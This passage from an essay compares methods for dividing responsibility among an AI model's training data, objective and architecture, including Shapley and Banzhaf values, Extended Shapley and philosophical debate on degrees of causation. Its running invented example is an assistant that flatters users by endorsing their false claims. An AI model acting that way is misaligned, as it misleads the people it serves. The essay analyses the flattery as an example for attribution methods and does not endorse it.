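This also shows why the four axioms allow only one rule. Linearity lets us divide each row separately and add up the results. Under the null-player axiom, factors outside the row receive nothing. Efficiency requires the members to receive the whole dividend, and symmetry requires equal parts.

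Anyone who trains all eight versions of the assistant can calculate the dividends, but the equal division of joint dividends comes from the symmetry axiom. Without that axiom, they could be split in other proportions. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes the full range of results, as well as weighted Shapley values, which use unequal proportions chosen in advance. In the mixed case, if no factor may receive a negative part, the data's share can be anywhere from 10 to 70 points, the objective's from 0 to 50 and the architecture's from 0 to 60. Each range runs from the factor's effect alone to its but-for drop.

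The pure case has a single dividend of 80 points, which belongs to all three factors together. Each factor gets a third, or 26.7 points, only because of the symmetry axiom and the number of factors listed. The eight training runs don't show that the data contributed a third, since a split of 50%, 25% and 25% would fit them equally well. Dehez remarks, and for joint necessity this seems right, that Shapley first wanted to know what a player may reasonably expect from a game, but that efficiency and symmetry make the value more of a normative tool.

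Dividends can also be negative, which happens when causes are redundant. Take the pure case with the spring and autumn batches of faulty ratings. The spring batch, hard optimization and the large network have a dividend of 80 points. So do the autumn batch and the same two partners. Since the rate with everything present is still 80%, the set of all four factors has a dividend of −80, which cancels the double count. Each batch then gets

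80/3 − 80/4 = 6.7 points,

while the objective and the architecture get 33.3 each. The two batches together receive 13.3 points, half of what the data got as a single factor. Yet correcting all the ratings would remove the flattery just as completely as before. Under the rule of Braham and van Hees, the data's share also falls, from a third to a quarter. An engineer who wanted to make the data look less important could therefore list redundant batches separately, and one who wanted the opposite could list separately the parts that the flattery cannot do without.

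### The Banzhaf value

The index that Braham and van Hees arrive at is a generalized form of the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure the power of voters on a committee. Without the normalization, one can apply the same idea to rates. Instead of averaging over orders of arrival, the Banzhaf value averages a factor's contribution over all sets of the other factors, as if a coin toss decided whether each of the others was present. In the mixed case,

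D: (10 + 20 + 30 + 70) / 4 = 32.5

O: (0 + 10 + 10 + 50) / 4 = 17.5

A: (0 + 20 + 10 + 60) / 4 = 22.5

These figures sum to 72.5, although the rate is 80.

The other 7.5 points are the part of the three-way dividend that no factor receives. A factor is credited with a joint dividend only when all its partners are present. With one partner, that happens half the time, so the two members of a pair get half each, which adds up to the whole dividend. With two partners, it happens a quarter of the time, so the three factors together get only three quarters of the 30-point dividend, leaving 7.5 points unassigned. The unassigned share grows quickly with the number of partners. If an effect required ten factors, each would get 1/512 of it, and all ten together about 2%.

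Dehez states the general condition for averages of this kind to add up. One requirement is that the weights on each factor's contribution when all the others are already present sum to 1. With three factors, the Shapley value meets this requirement because it gives each of these contributions a weight of 1/3. The Banzhaf value gives each a weight of 1/4, so its weights sum to only 3/4.

The Banzhaf value is still a sensible measure of average effects, such as how much difference the faulty ratings would make on average if a company chose its objective and network by tossing coins. But its figures don't add up to the 80 points. Rescaling them to total 80 gives 35.9 for the data, 19.3 for the objective and 24.8 for the architecture, which are close to the Shapley values in this example. Rescaling restores efficiency but gives up linearity, a property Braham and van Hees don't want anyway.

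### Dividing an outcome that has already happened

All these figures describe a rate over many conversations, but someone the assistant misled might ask what was responsible for that one answer. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses such questions for two factors that are each either present or absent. Its main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data it uses, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

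They sort people into types according to what would have happened to them under each combination of exposures. Some would get cancer only from both exposures together, some from smoking but not asbestos, some from asbestos but not smoking, and some from either one. Others would get it regardless of exposure, and the rest would never get it. The worker can't be of the last type, because he got cancer. Nobody can observe which of the remaining types he belongs to, because we see only what happened under the exposures he actually had.

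Luo and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that people with different exposures don't differ in other ways that affect their risk, a condition that randomized experiments meet by design. The second is that neither exposure protects anyone from cancer. The third is a rule for dividing responsibility within each type. An exposure that was the only active cause gets 100%. If the cancer required both exposures, or if either would have been enough, each gets 50%. If the cancer would have occurred anyway, both get zero. An exposure's average responsibility is its expected share under this rule among people with cancer.

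Writing r with a subscript for each of the four risks, they derive

smoking's share = (r_both + r_smoking − r_asbestos − r_neither) / (2 × r_both).

This gives 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for the worker's background risk. These shares are exact even though we don't know how common the types are. From the four risks, we can tell only that between 66.74% and 78.94% of such patients needed both exposures to become ill. The uncertainty cancels out in the shares because the rule splits the "both" and "either" types evenly.

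Luo and colleagues' formula is the two-factor Shapley value divided by the risk with both exposures, though they do not mention the Shapley value. Smoking adds 0.83 points if it is counted first and 3.84 if it is counted second. The average is 2.335, which is 51.77% of 4.51, the risk with both exposures.

When both factors were necessary, each gets half because the rule stipulates it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and try other rules on the same data. One rule, meant for cases where negligent exposure to asbestos seems more blameworthy than smoking, assigns 60% of the "both" type to asbestos and 40% to smoking, and changes the shares for the other types too. Asbestos then gets between 56.19% and 57.41% overall, which makes it the main cause. Under a rule that gives more weight to the patient's own vulnerability, the background share rises to 37.38%, and neither exposure reaches a third.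 Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field.

They have not yet extended their formula to three factors, so we have to hold one fixed to apply it to the assistant. If we take the large network as given, the rate in the mixed case is 0% with neither of the other factors, 30% with the faulty ratings alone, 10% with hard optimization alone and 80% with both. For a conversation in which the assistant endorsed a false claim, the formula assigns 62.5% to the data and 37.5% to the objective. In the pure case it assigns 50% to each. The formula assumes that no factor protects anyone, which here means that neither factor would have prevented flattery in any conversation. This is stronger than assuming that each factor raises the average rate, because the average can rise even if a factor prevents flattery in some conversations.

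All the rules that yield shares divide the pure case equally. Their agreement is weak evidence that the equal split is correct, because each rule treats the factors symmetrically from the start. In the mixed case, the rules give different shares even when they use the same eight rates.

| Rule | Pure case (D, O, A) | Mixed case (D, O, A) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for drop | 80, 80, 80 points; sum 240 | 70, 50, 60 points; sum 180 |
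| NESS test | All are causes | All are causes, except O at a 25% threshold |
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 at a 50% threshold; 1, 1/2, 1/2 at 15% |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/3 each | 1/3 each at a 50% threshold; 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 at 15% |
| Shapley value | 26.7 points each; sum 80 | 35, 20, 25 points; sum 80 |
| Banzhaf value | 20 points each; sum 60 | 32.5, 17.5, 22.5 points; sum 72.5 |
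| Banzhaf value, rescaled | 26.7 points each; sum 80 | 35.9, 19.3, 24.8 points; sum 80 |
| Luo and colleagues, with A held fixed | D 50%, O 50% | D 62.5%, O 37.5% |

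## Is a share of a joint effect a fact about the world?

In the mixed case, the Shapley value gives the faulty ratings 35 of the 80 points and the Banzhaf value gives them 32.5. At least one of these figures is wrong if the ratings have a true share; otherwise, both only summarize the same eight training runs. Geneticists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether causes have true shares of a joint effect, mostly in the case of genes and environment.

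### Bricks and mortar

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinted from 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, comparing the volumes of the two materials would be absurd. Lewontin finds it even more absurd to attribute some inches of a person's height to genes and the rest to environment. He thinks that when causes interact, nobody can assign each of them a separate quantity of the outcome.

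He distinguishes this from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work. If an assistant flatters its users, an engineer can sensibly ask whether it learned this in training or was following an instruction to agree with everyone, and that question may have a clear answer. But the data and the objective worked together to produce a learned habit, so asking how much of it came from each is a different kind of question.

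Geneticists usually deal with this by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. The standard method, analysis of variance, splits each individual's deviation from the average into parts for genes, environment, their interaction and random error. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with another, because the result describes a particular population and not the causes of anybody's height.

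As with phenylketonuria, the answer depends on the population, and we can use the mixed case to quantify this dependence. If every company uses a large network, four kinds of assistant are possible.

| | Imitation | Hard optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected ratings | 0% | 10% |
| Faulty ratings | 30% | 80% |

Suppose that all four kinds are equally common. The average rate is 30%. Assistants with faulty ratings average 55% and those with corrected ratings average 5%, so the data move the rate 25 points above or below the overall average. The objective moves it 15 points, since the averages are 45% and 15%. The interaction accounts for another 10 points up or down. Variance is the average squared deviation, so the total is

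25² + 15² + 10² = 625 + 225 + 100 = 950,

and the data explain 625/950, or 66%, of the variation. The next table repeats the calculation for other populations of companies.

| Companies surveyed | Data | Objective | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All optimize hard, half use faulty ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All use faulty ratings, half optimize hard | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All four kinds equally common | 66% | 24% | 11% |
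| Half of each ratings group optimize hard, nine in ten use faulty ratings | 28% | 67% | 5% |

The same assistant, trained with faulty ratings and hard optimization, could belong to any of these populations, but the share of variation due to the data ranges from none to all depending on the population.

Lewontin also warns that removing one source of variation does not always reduce the total. If all four kinds are equally common and every company then switches to hard optimization, only the 10% and 80% rates remain. The variance rises from 950 to 1,225, although the companies now differ in only one respect.

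Lewontin recommends studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The grid of four rates is such a table. He notes that nobody can compile one for complex human traits, because we cannot raise the same genotype in several environments. Biologists can compile one for plants and flies, and engineers can compile one for AI systems by retraining them, if they can afford to.

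He allows one exception, which is that analysis of variance does recover how the causes work if their effects simply add. Suppose that the assistant with both faults had a rate of 40% instead of 80%. Faulty ratings would then add 30 points under either objective, and hard optimization would add 10 points with either set of ratings. The percentages of variance would still depend on how common each choice was, but the 30 and the 10 would not, so we could credit them to their separate causes just as we can credit each of the two men with the bricks he laid.

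### Contribution and difference

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010; first published in 1988) considers a particle that both gravity and electricity accelerate. A physicist can calculate each force's contribution from the particle and its surroundings, using Newton's law for gravity and Coulomb's law for electricity. Because forces add, the contribution of gravity equals the difference it makes. If gravity supplies 6 units of acceleration and electricity supplies 4 in the same direction, removing gravity would reduce the acceleration from 10 to 4.

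Sober finds no answer to how much Jane's genes and environment each contributed to her height, because no law assigns some of her centimeters to her genes and the rest to her environment. We can still ask what difference her genes made by comparing her with people who had other genes and a similar environment, but the answer depends on those people as well as on Jane.

A single trained assistant is like Jane. We can measure what difference the faulty ratings made by training a second assistant on corrected ratings, and in the mixed case the difference is 70 points. But this is a difference between two assistants, not a portion of the first assistant's behavior that came from its data, so examining the first assistant more closely would not reveal it.

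One step of training shows why. Suppose that a model has a single weight of 0.5 and multiplies its input by that weight. A training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3. The model outputs 1, which is 2 too low. When the objective penalizes squared errors, the usual training rule changes the weight by a small step size times the error times the input. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by

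0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4.

If the objective penalizes absolute errors, only the direction of the error matters, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. If the correct answer had been 1, the weight would not have moved under either objective. The data supply the input and the correct answer, the objective determines how the error counts, and the architecture is why the update is multiplied by the input. These contributions are multiplied together, so no part of the 0.4 comes from the data alone, just as no part of a rectangle's area comes from its width alone.

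Training examples are different, because their effects within a single step add together. If the same step includes a second example with an input of 1 and a correct answer of 2.5, that example raises the weight by another 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. The weight then rises by 0.6 in total, 0.4 from the first example and 0.2 from the second. Over many steps, the effect of each example depends on the weights that earlier examples have produced, so the contributions no longer stay separate. Still, dividing an effect among examples makes more sense than dividing it between the examples and the objective.

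How much difference a factor makes depends on which training runs are compared. When the network is large, the faulty ratings make a difference of 70 points under hard optimization and 30 points under imitation. Both figures are correct, and their average describes the runs someone chose to include.

### The case against degrees

In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough recent case that causation between particular events does not come in degrees. They find it plausible that one type of cause can be stronger than another in a population, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is. Their argument therefore rules out saying that faulty ratings were more of a cause of one assistant's flattery than hard optimization was, but it leaves open whether faulty ratings are the stronger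 cause of flattery across this year's assistants.

Baron and colleagues focus on what they call the argument from practice. According to this argument, people reasonably hold some parties more responsible than others and treat some factors as more important in scientific explanations, and these practices would be unreasonable unless causation came in degrees. They accept that the practices are reasonable but deny that this requires causation to come in degrees.

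In one of their examples, which comes from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, three people each release ten liters of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the water, all of Y's evaporates, and all but one drop of Z's evaporates. X seems more culpable than Z. This could be because X was more of a cause of the pollution, or because X caused more pollution. On the second explanation, the amount of pollution varies, but causing it can still be a matter of yes or no.

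The polluted lake is like the wall that both men built from bricks, because we can trace each liter of pollution to its source. An effect has no such separate parts when its causes are jointly necessary. If neither the data nor the objective would have produced any flattery without the other, we cannot say that the data caused more of it than the objective did.

Baron and colleagues have a more general reply for cases like this. Anyone who says that one factor was more of a cause than another must have a reason, such as that it was closer to being necessary or that it raised the probability more. That reason can then be used in place of the degree of causation, which they call "cutting out the middleman". A team deciding which fault to repair could use the but-for drops without first converting them into degrees of causation.

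One could object that causation itself can be eliminated in the same way, by talking only about what would have happened otherwise. Baron and colleagues concede that their reply so far shows only that we can do without degrees of causation. To show that we should, they argue that the rival measures disagree and that each matters for something. In their example, one author of a paper has the idea but does little work, another spends the most hours on references and tidying, and a third writes most of the words. The idea was the most necessary contribution, and the hours may have come closest to being sufficient. They think the question of which is the true measure of contribution has no sensible answer.

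The same can happen with the three factors. In the mixed case, the faulty ratings have both the largest effect alone and the largest but-for drop. Suppose instead that the faulty ratings produce flattery in 20% of conversations by themselves, while hard optimization and the large network together produce it in a different 60%. The ratings are then the only factor with any effect alone, but they have the smallest but-for drop, because correcting them removes 20 points while replacing either of the others removes 60. A team with money for one repair should leave the ratings until later. A team that wants to reuse one of the three components in an otherwise sound project should worry about the ratings first. Both teams can decide without settling which factor was more of a cause.

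Baron and colleagues use Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about combining voters' preferences, to argue against combining the measures into an overall ranking. They require that a method for combining them work for any set of rankings, rank one cause above another whenever every measure does, compare two causes without regard to a third, and not let any single measure always decide. No method that produces a complete ranking can meet all four conditions.

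This argument is convincing for words, hours and ideas, but less so for the flattery. Arrow's theorem applies when we know only how each measure ranks the causes. The effects of the three factors are all in percentage points, so we can average them, as the Shapley value does, and rank the averages. The weight we give to each effect is still arbitrary.

### What the defenders measure

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) agrees with Lewontin that analysis of variance is a poor measure of a cause's importance. He describes a farmer whose plants yield 4 units each. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6, a new strain of plant would raise it to 8, and both together would lower it to 2. A farmer who can afford only one improvement should buy the new strain. But the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses, so in an analysis of variance the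 strain has no effect of its own. The average for the new strain includes the yield from buying both improvements, which this farmer cannot afford.

Unlike Lewontin, Northcott thinks that we can measure the strength of causes that work together. He defines the efficacy of a cause as the effect with the cause minus the effect with a baseline in its place, keeping the background as constant as possible. In his example, a corn plant with an expensive strain's genes and the best fertilizer grows to 145 cm. Without working genes, or without an environment it could live in, the plant would have had no height, so genes and environment each have an efficacy of 145 cm. Against the average of the other strains and fertilizers on offer, the genes added 7.5 cm and the fertilizer added 45 cm. Northcott concludes that genes and environment are inseparable in one sense of importance, while in another sense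 one can matter more, and that both senses come from the same formula with different baselines.

Two causes of a 145 cm plant can each have an efficacy of 145 cm. Northcott argues that this is not paradoxical, because we have to calculate the efficacy of both together separately instead of adding, and it is also 145 cm, not 290 cm. In the pure case, likewise, the data, the objective and the architecture each have an efficacy of 80 points, the same as their but-for drops, and so do all three together. Northcott has shown that a joint cause can have a definite strength, but this doesn't support shares that add up to 100%.

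He also has an answer to Sober's point about alternatives outside Jane. We want to know how tall Jane herself would have been, and other people's heights are only a substitute for that. Similarly, a second training run is a substitute for what would have happened in the first one. This seems right, and it makes the size of a difference a fact about this assistant once someone has specified the alternative.

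Kaiserman (2016) takes a middle position in *Causal Contribution*. He argues that causation has no degrees, but that several causes can contribute to different extents to the single causing of an effect. Baron and colleagues explain the idea with two people who together surround a tree. Neither surrounds it more than the other, though one may contribute more to the surrounding. They classify Kaiserman's measure, and the one in Beebee and Kaiserman's *Causal Contribution in War* (2020), as measures of how close each cause comes to being sufficient. Helen Beebee co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the 2025 attack on such accounts.

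A cause can be necessary for an effect without being close to sufficient for it. A forest fire needs oxygen, but oxygen is always present in forests and fires are rare, so oxygen is far from sufficient, while a lightning strike is much closer.

Philosophers usually spell out closeness as a probability, which leads to an odd result under joint necessity. Suppose that 10% of companies use faulty ratings, 50% optimize hard and 90% use large networks, and that these choices are independent. In the pure case, the chance that an assistant endorses a false claim is then

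given faulty ratings: 0.5 × 0.9 × 80% = 36%

given hard optimization: 0.1 × 0.9 × 80% = 7.2%

given a large network: 0.1 × 0.5 × 80% = 4%.

The ratings come closest to being sufficient, but only because they are the rarest of the three factors. If careful raters and large networks both became rare, the order would reverse without any change to this assistant. This is the same problem Lewontin raised about populations. We could avoid it by holding the other two factors fixed, but then all three would be equally sufficient, because each completes the set when the other two are present and has no effect when they are absent.

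Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, deny that necessary causes must contribute equally. In their example, ten units of a chemical are just enough to wipe out a species of fish, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one. Both companies' contributions were necessary, but the first company came much closer to wiping out the species alone. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, answers the objection from joint necessity similarly. If someone needs ten gallons of water in a tank and the only water available is Suzy's seven gallons and Timmy's three, it seems natural that Suzy contributes more.

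These are the best examples for the defenders, and they show that causes can have unequal shares even when each was necessary. They work because the causes can be measured in the same unit. Nine units of a chemical are more than one, although nine alone would not have wiped out the species. Two batches of similar ratings might also be comparable in this way. But a file of ratings, a formula for the reward and a number of layers have no common unit, so comparing amounts cannot rank them in the pure case.

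Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs add a condition that conflicts with the rules in the previous section. Under this condition, a cause's contribution should not shrink because somebody adds another independent cause that would also have been enough. If two companies have each dumped ten units and a third does the same, the first two should not become less responsible. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs follow Kaiserman in calling it a "pie fallacy" to assume that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. The Shapley value violates their condition, because two redundant batches of ratings received only 6.7 points each when both were listed.

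They describe their project as conceptual engineering. They want a concept of graded causation that suits judgments of moral responsibility, and they choose among measures accordingly. That aim is legitimate, but a measure chosen this way can't also serve as independent evidence that responsibility depends on degrees of causation.

The newest defense, *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026), appeals to psychology and scientific practice. It cites an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues about businesses that dumped waste, in which some participants were 100% confident that a particular business was a weak cause. The paper uses this result to respond to Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give causes middling ratings are merely unsure. In other experiments, people's ratings varied consistently with how much a cause raised the probability of the outcome,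 whichever scale the researchers used.

One of these findings is that when a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. When either would have been enough and both occur, they rate the more likely event higher. So if nearly every company used large networks and hard optimization, people would probably single out the faulty ratings as the cause of the flattery. Their judgments would reflect how unusual the ratings were, much as the probability calculation did. Such judgments help identify what was different about one company, but they do not show how much of the flattery the ratings produced.

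Illari and colleagues also argue that scientists need degrees because they have too many causes to consider. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Someone with diabetes who wants to prevent another episode of low blood sugar needs to know which of many factors mattered most. Existing methods can estimate how much a meal or a walk changed the probability, timing or severity of an episode, and Illari and colleagues are content to let users choose among these three measures. They note that researchers also disagree about how to score a healthy diet but still agree that a poor one causes disease.

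### Facts and words

Demirtas thinks that the conflict between measures proves little, because utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, and few people conclude that moral rightness is an illusion. But a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about whether a particular lie is wrong cannot both be correct, whereas conflicting measures can both be correct because they measure different things. In the example with two separate sources of flattery, the ratings have both the largest effect alone and the smallest but-for drop.

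Much of the dispute therefore concerns the word "contribution". Baron and colleagues, Northcott, and Illari and colleagues could accept the same table of eight rates and agree on what every repair would achieve. Northcott would call a but-for drop the strength of a cause, Illari and colleagues would accept it as one useful degree among several, and Baron and colleagues would call it a difference without mentioning causation. They are also closer on responsibility than they appear, since Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

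Other disagreements are factual. Psychologists can test whether people think of causes in degrees, and the evidence favors Illari and colleagues. A training run can show what the rate would be with corrected ratings. Training runs can also show whether two factors interact, although the answer can depend on the scale. If the rate is 10% with neither fault, 20% with either fault alone and 40% with both, the faults interact in percentage points, because adding 10 points for each fault would give only 30%. They don't interact on a logarithmic scale, because each fault doubles the rate whether or not the other is present.

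When all three factors are jointly necessary, no rescaling of the rates makes their effects additive. In the pure case, seven of the eight combinations have the same rate and only the full combination differs. On any scale, no single factor or pair adds anything, but all three together do. If the effects were additive, three factors that each add nothing alone would also add nothing together. The 80 points therefore have no separate parts belonging to the data, the objective and the architecture, so no division of them into shares can be a measurement.

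## Compared with what other objective, architecture or data?

Before applying any rule to divide the 80 points, we have to choose what replaces the data, the objective and the architecture when each is removed. In the invented example, "without D" meant "with the corrected ratings instead", and the objective and the architecture had replacements too. Other replacements would have produced different shares.

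The difference an objective or architecture makes depends on what we compare it with, as Sober argued about Jane's genes. Neither can be removed without a replacement, because training without an objective has no direction in which to move the weights, and a model without an architecture has no weights. Engineers can skip a whole stage of training, but then the model from the previous stage becomes the baseline. The choice of comparison hardly matters for a single training example, because an engineer can delete one rating from a file of thousands and train on the rest.

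### A milder replacement

In the mixed case, replacing hard optimization with imitation lowers the rate from 80% to 30%. The company might instead consider a smaller change, such as maximizing the same learned reward but stopping early. Suppose this lowers the rate only to 60%, and the other three runs without hard optimization give the same rates as before.

| | Baseline: imitation | Baseline: early stopping |
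|---|---|---|
| Rate with D and A but not O | 30% | 60% |
| But-for drop for O | 50 points | 20 points |
| Shapley value of D | 35 | 40 |
| Shapley value of O | 20 | 10 |
| Shapley value of A | 25 | 30 |

The objective's share halves, although the actual assistant is the same in both columns. If replacing only the objective leaves a rate of x%, the objective's share is (90 − x)/3 points, which is zero when x is 90 and negative when x is higher.

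The interaction also changes with the baseline. With imitation as the baseline, 30 points appear only when all three factors are present. With early stopping, no points require all three, and the part that requires only the faulty ratings and the large network grows from 20 points to 50. In the pure case, early stopping might leave the rate at 80%. Hard optimization would then not be a cause, and the data and the architecture would get 40 points each. The claim that every factor was needed is therefore always relative to the replacements used for comparison.

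### Extended Shapley

Extended Shapley, which Yona and colleagues first published in 2019 and revised in 2021, is the most direct attempt to divide a model's performance between its data and its algorithm. It assigns one share of the performance to each training example and one to the learning algorithm, which covers the objective, architecture and training procedure together. It compares including each example with leaving it out, and compares the algorithm with a benchmark, such as a standard classifier that anyone could download.

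Yona and colleagues adapt the four Shapley axioms (efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity) to divide credit between the algorithm and the training examples. The total to divide is the algorithm's performance on the full dataset, and an algorithm that always performs exactly like the benchmark algorithm gets zero. They add a fifth axiom, which says that if switching from the benchmark to the algorithm always has the same effect as adding a particular example, the algorithm and that example get equal values.

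Only one rule satisfies all five. Write a(S) for the performance of the algorithm when it learns from a set of examples S, b(S) for the performance of the benchmark on the same set, and n for the total number of examples. The algorithm's value is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)! ] × [ a(S) − b(S) ],

where the sum runs over every possible set of examples. This is the ordinary Shapley value with the switch from benchmark to algorithm as one extra player. It amounts to picking a size from 0 to n at random, picking a random set of that size, training both algorithms on it and averaging the difference in their performance.

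Yona and colleagues first considered a more even-handed design in which the benchmark was also a player, and a coalition containing both algorithms would use whichever performed better. They rejected it because a developer could earn credit by submitting a copy of the benchmark under a new name. For example, if either version reaches 80% accuracy and the dataset counts as a single player, the Shapley value gives 53.3 points to the data and 13.3 to each version. They instead treat the benchmark as common knowledge that earns no credit of its own, so a copy earns none either.

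That seems right for credit but less convincing for harm. If a company copies a flawed objective from its competitors, and the competitors' objective is the benchmark, all of the harm is attributed to the data and none to the algorithm, even if a different objective would have prevented it.

Requiring the algorithm to count like one more example also has a large effect on its share of responsibility. If a failure needs the algorithm and all 1,000 training examples, the algorithm's share is 1/1,001. If the failure needs the algorithm and any one of the examples, its share is 1,000/1,001. The shares differ because the examples are redundant in the second case, even though in both cases replacing the algorithm or removing the whole dataset would prevent the failure, so both are necessary.

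### Two experiments on credit and loss

In one experiment, Yona and colleagues predicted three cancers, each from the health records of 1,000 people. They compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a benchmark of logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The benchmark was more accurate for ovarian cancer, at 71.9% against 69.0%, and the two were practically equal for lung cancer, at about 63%. The random forest still got a positive value for all three cancers because it did better than the benchmark when there were fewer records to learn from.

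A hospital that already has all 1,000 records would do better to use logistic regression for ovarian cancer. The positive value comes from comparing the two methods over training sets of every size, and the hospital has no reason to use most of those sizes.

Another experiment comes closer to showing joint necessity. Its artificial dataset contains three groups of points, one of which has the wrong labels in training but the right ones in the test. The benchmark can separate points only with a single straight line, so it cannot learn the wrong labels and scores 100% on the test. The algorithm can use two lines. It learns the wrong labels and scores 80% when the mislabeled group makes up a fifth of the data. The 20-point loss requires both the wrong labels and an algorithm flexible enough to learn them.

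Yona and colleagues say that the answer to who is to blame lies "somewhere in between", and their method assigns the algorithm less than the full 20-point loss. The algorithm's share depends on what counts as a player. The two algorithms differ only when all three groups are present. If each group is one player, the formula gives that case a weight of 1/4, so the algorithm gets 5 of the 20 lost points. If each of 1,000 data points is a player, almost every random set includes all three groups, so the algorithm gets more than 99% of the loss.

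### The gender classifier

In the experiment closest to the PULSE dispute, Yona and colleagues trained a program to classify faces as male or female, using 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. On a more balanced test set, the program was 94% accurate overall, but 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. They compared it with a benchmark they assumed had no gap between groups. Using Extended Shapley, they attributed 22.1 of the 22.9 points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data, and concluded that the algorithm's design was responsible for most of the disparity.

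This result is weak evidence against the view that bias comes from data. Because the benchmark's gap is always zero, the algorithm's value is its average gap over training sets of all sizes. The data's share is the amount by which the gap with all 1,000 photographs exceeds that average. That share is small because the classifier was about as unequal with fewer photographs as with all of them.

Random subsets of a skewed collection are usually skewed too, so the calculation hardly ever includes a balanced set, which is the alternative people have in mind when they blame the data. The 0.8 is also a net figure. Photographs of men tended to widen the gap and photographs of Black women did most to narrow it, so larger effects may have canceled out.

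The result depends just as much on the benchmark. The algorithm's own average gap is 22.1 points, so we can calculate what the result would have been with other benchmarks.

| Average gap of the benchmark | Assigned to the algorithm | Assigned to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (the published result) | 22.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 points | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| 20 points | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| 22.1 points (such as a copy of the algorithm) | 0 | 22.9 |

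Yona and colleagues suggest that a classifier that gives every face the same label could serve as the perfectly equal benchmark. This appears to be a slip, because a program that labels everyone male is right about every man and wrong about every woman, a gap of 100 points on their measure. With that benchmark, the algorithm's share would be about −78 points and the data's about 101. Tossing a coin for each face would give the zero gap they assume, but it would be useless as a classifier. They argue that a benchmark with low accuracy is acceptable because the experiment measures only equality. They also expect the algorithm's share to shrink under a measure that combined equality with accuracy, if greater equality always reduced accuracy.

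The calculation also leaves out most of the photographs that shaped the classifier. A network was first trained on more than 200,000 pictures of faces in the CelebA collection, none of which shows a player. It then turned each photograph of a player into 128 numbers, and the classifier learned only from those numbers. The classifier always uses this network and the assumed benchmark doesn't need it, so the calculation includes any inequality the network learned from CelebA in the algorithm's 22.1 points.

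Yona and colleagues hoped that others would extend the method to several algorithms and benchmarks, but there seems to be no direct successor. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026), a paper on adapting language models, computes Shapley scores for a model's weights and for its data as two separate games, so it never divides one total between them. The closest work may be *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), which divides a model's performance, relative to a default configuration, among settings such as the learning rate. It leaves complete machine-learning pipelines to future work.

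### Four candidate baselines

Outside the study of harms, too, the measured effect of an architecture depends on what it is compared with. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation an older design would need to match a newer one, training small models and extrapolating to large ones. They compared the same mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with two older designs. The advantage over LSTMs, the type of language model that Transformers replaced, grew by about 63% a year. The advantage over ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network every time, did not grow, because the newer models were always about twice as efficient.

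For the flattering assistant, at least four baselines seem reasonable: the best available options, the company's previous version, common practice in the industry, and a random choice. The table applies each to the pure case, on the assumption that the previous version differed only in its objective. The figures for common practice are the invented ones from the previous section, in which 10% of companies use faulty ratings, 50% optimize hard and 90% use large networks.

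| Baseline (pure case) | D | O | A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available options | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 80 |
| Previous version | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Common practice | 51.6 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 76.4 |
| A coin toss for each factor | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 70 |

The totals differ because an assistant built by following common practice or tossing a coin would sometimes flatter too. More surprisingly, the equal split under joint necessity disappears in two of the four rows.

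Common practice gives the large network only 3.6 points because its replacement is usually another large network. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect in methods that divide a model's prediction among its input features. Their example is a program that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is a man and a good lifter. If replacements come from the actual applicants, 90% of whom are men and half of whom are good lifters, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. If every combination is equally likely, each feature gets 0.375. Common practice is a good baseline for explaining why one assistant flatters more than its competitors, but it hides any fault that most of them share.

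Comparing with the previous version suits a team that wants to know which change introduced a problem, but it doesn't help with faults that were already there. In the example, the faulty ratings receive none of the responsibility, although correcting them would remove all the flattery.

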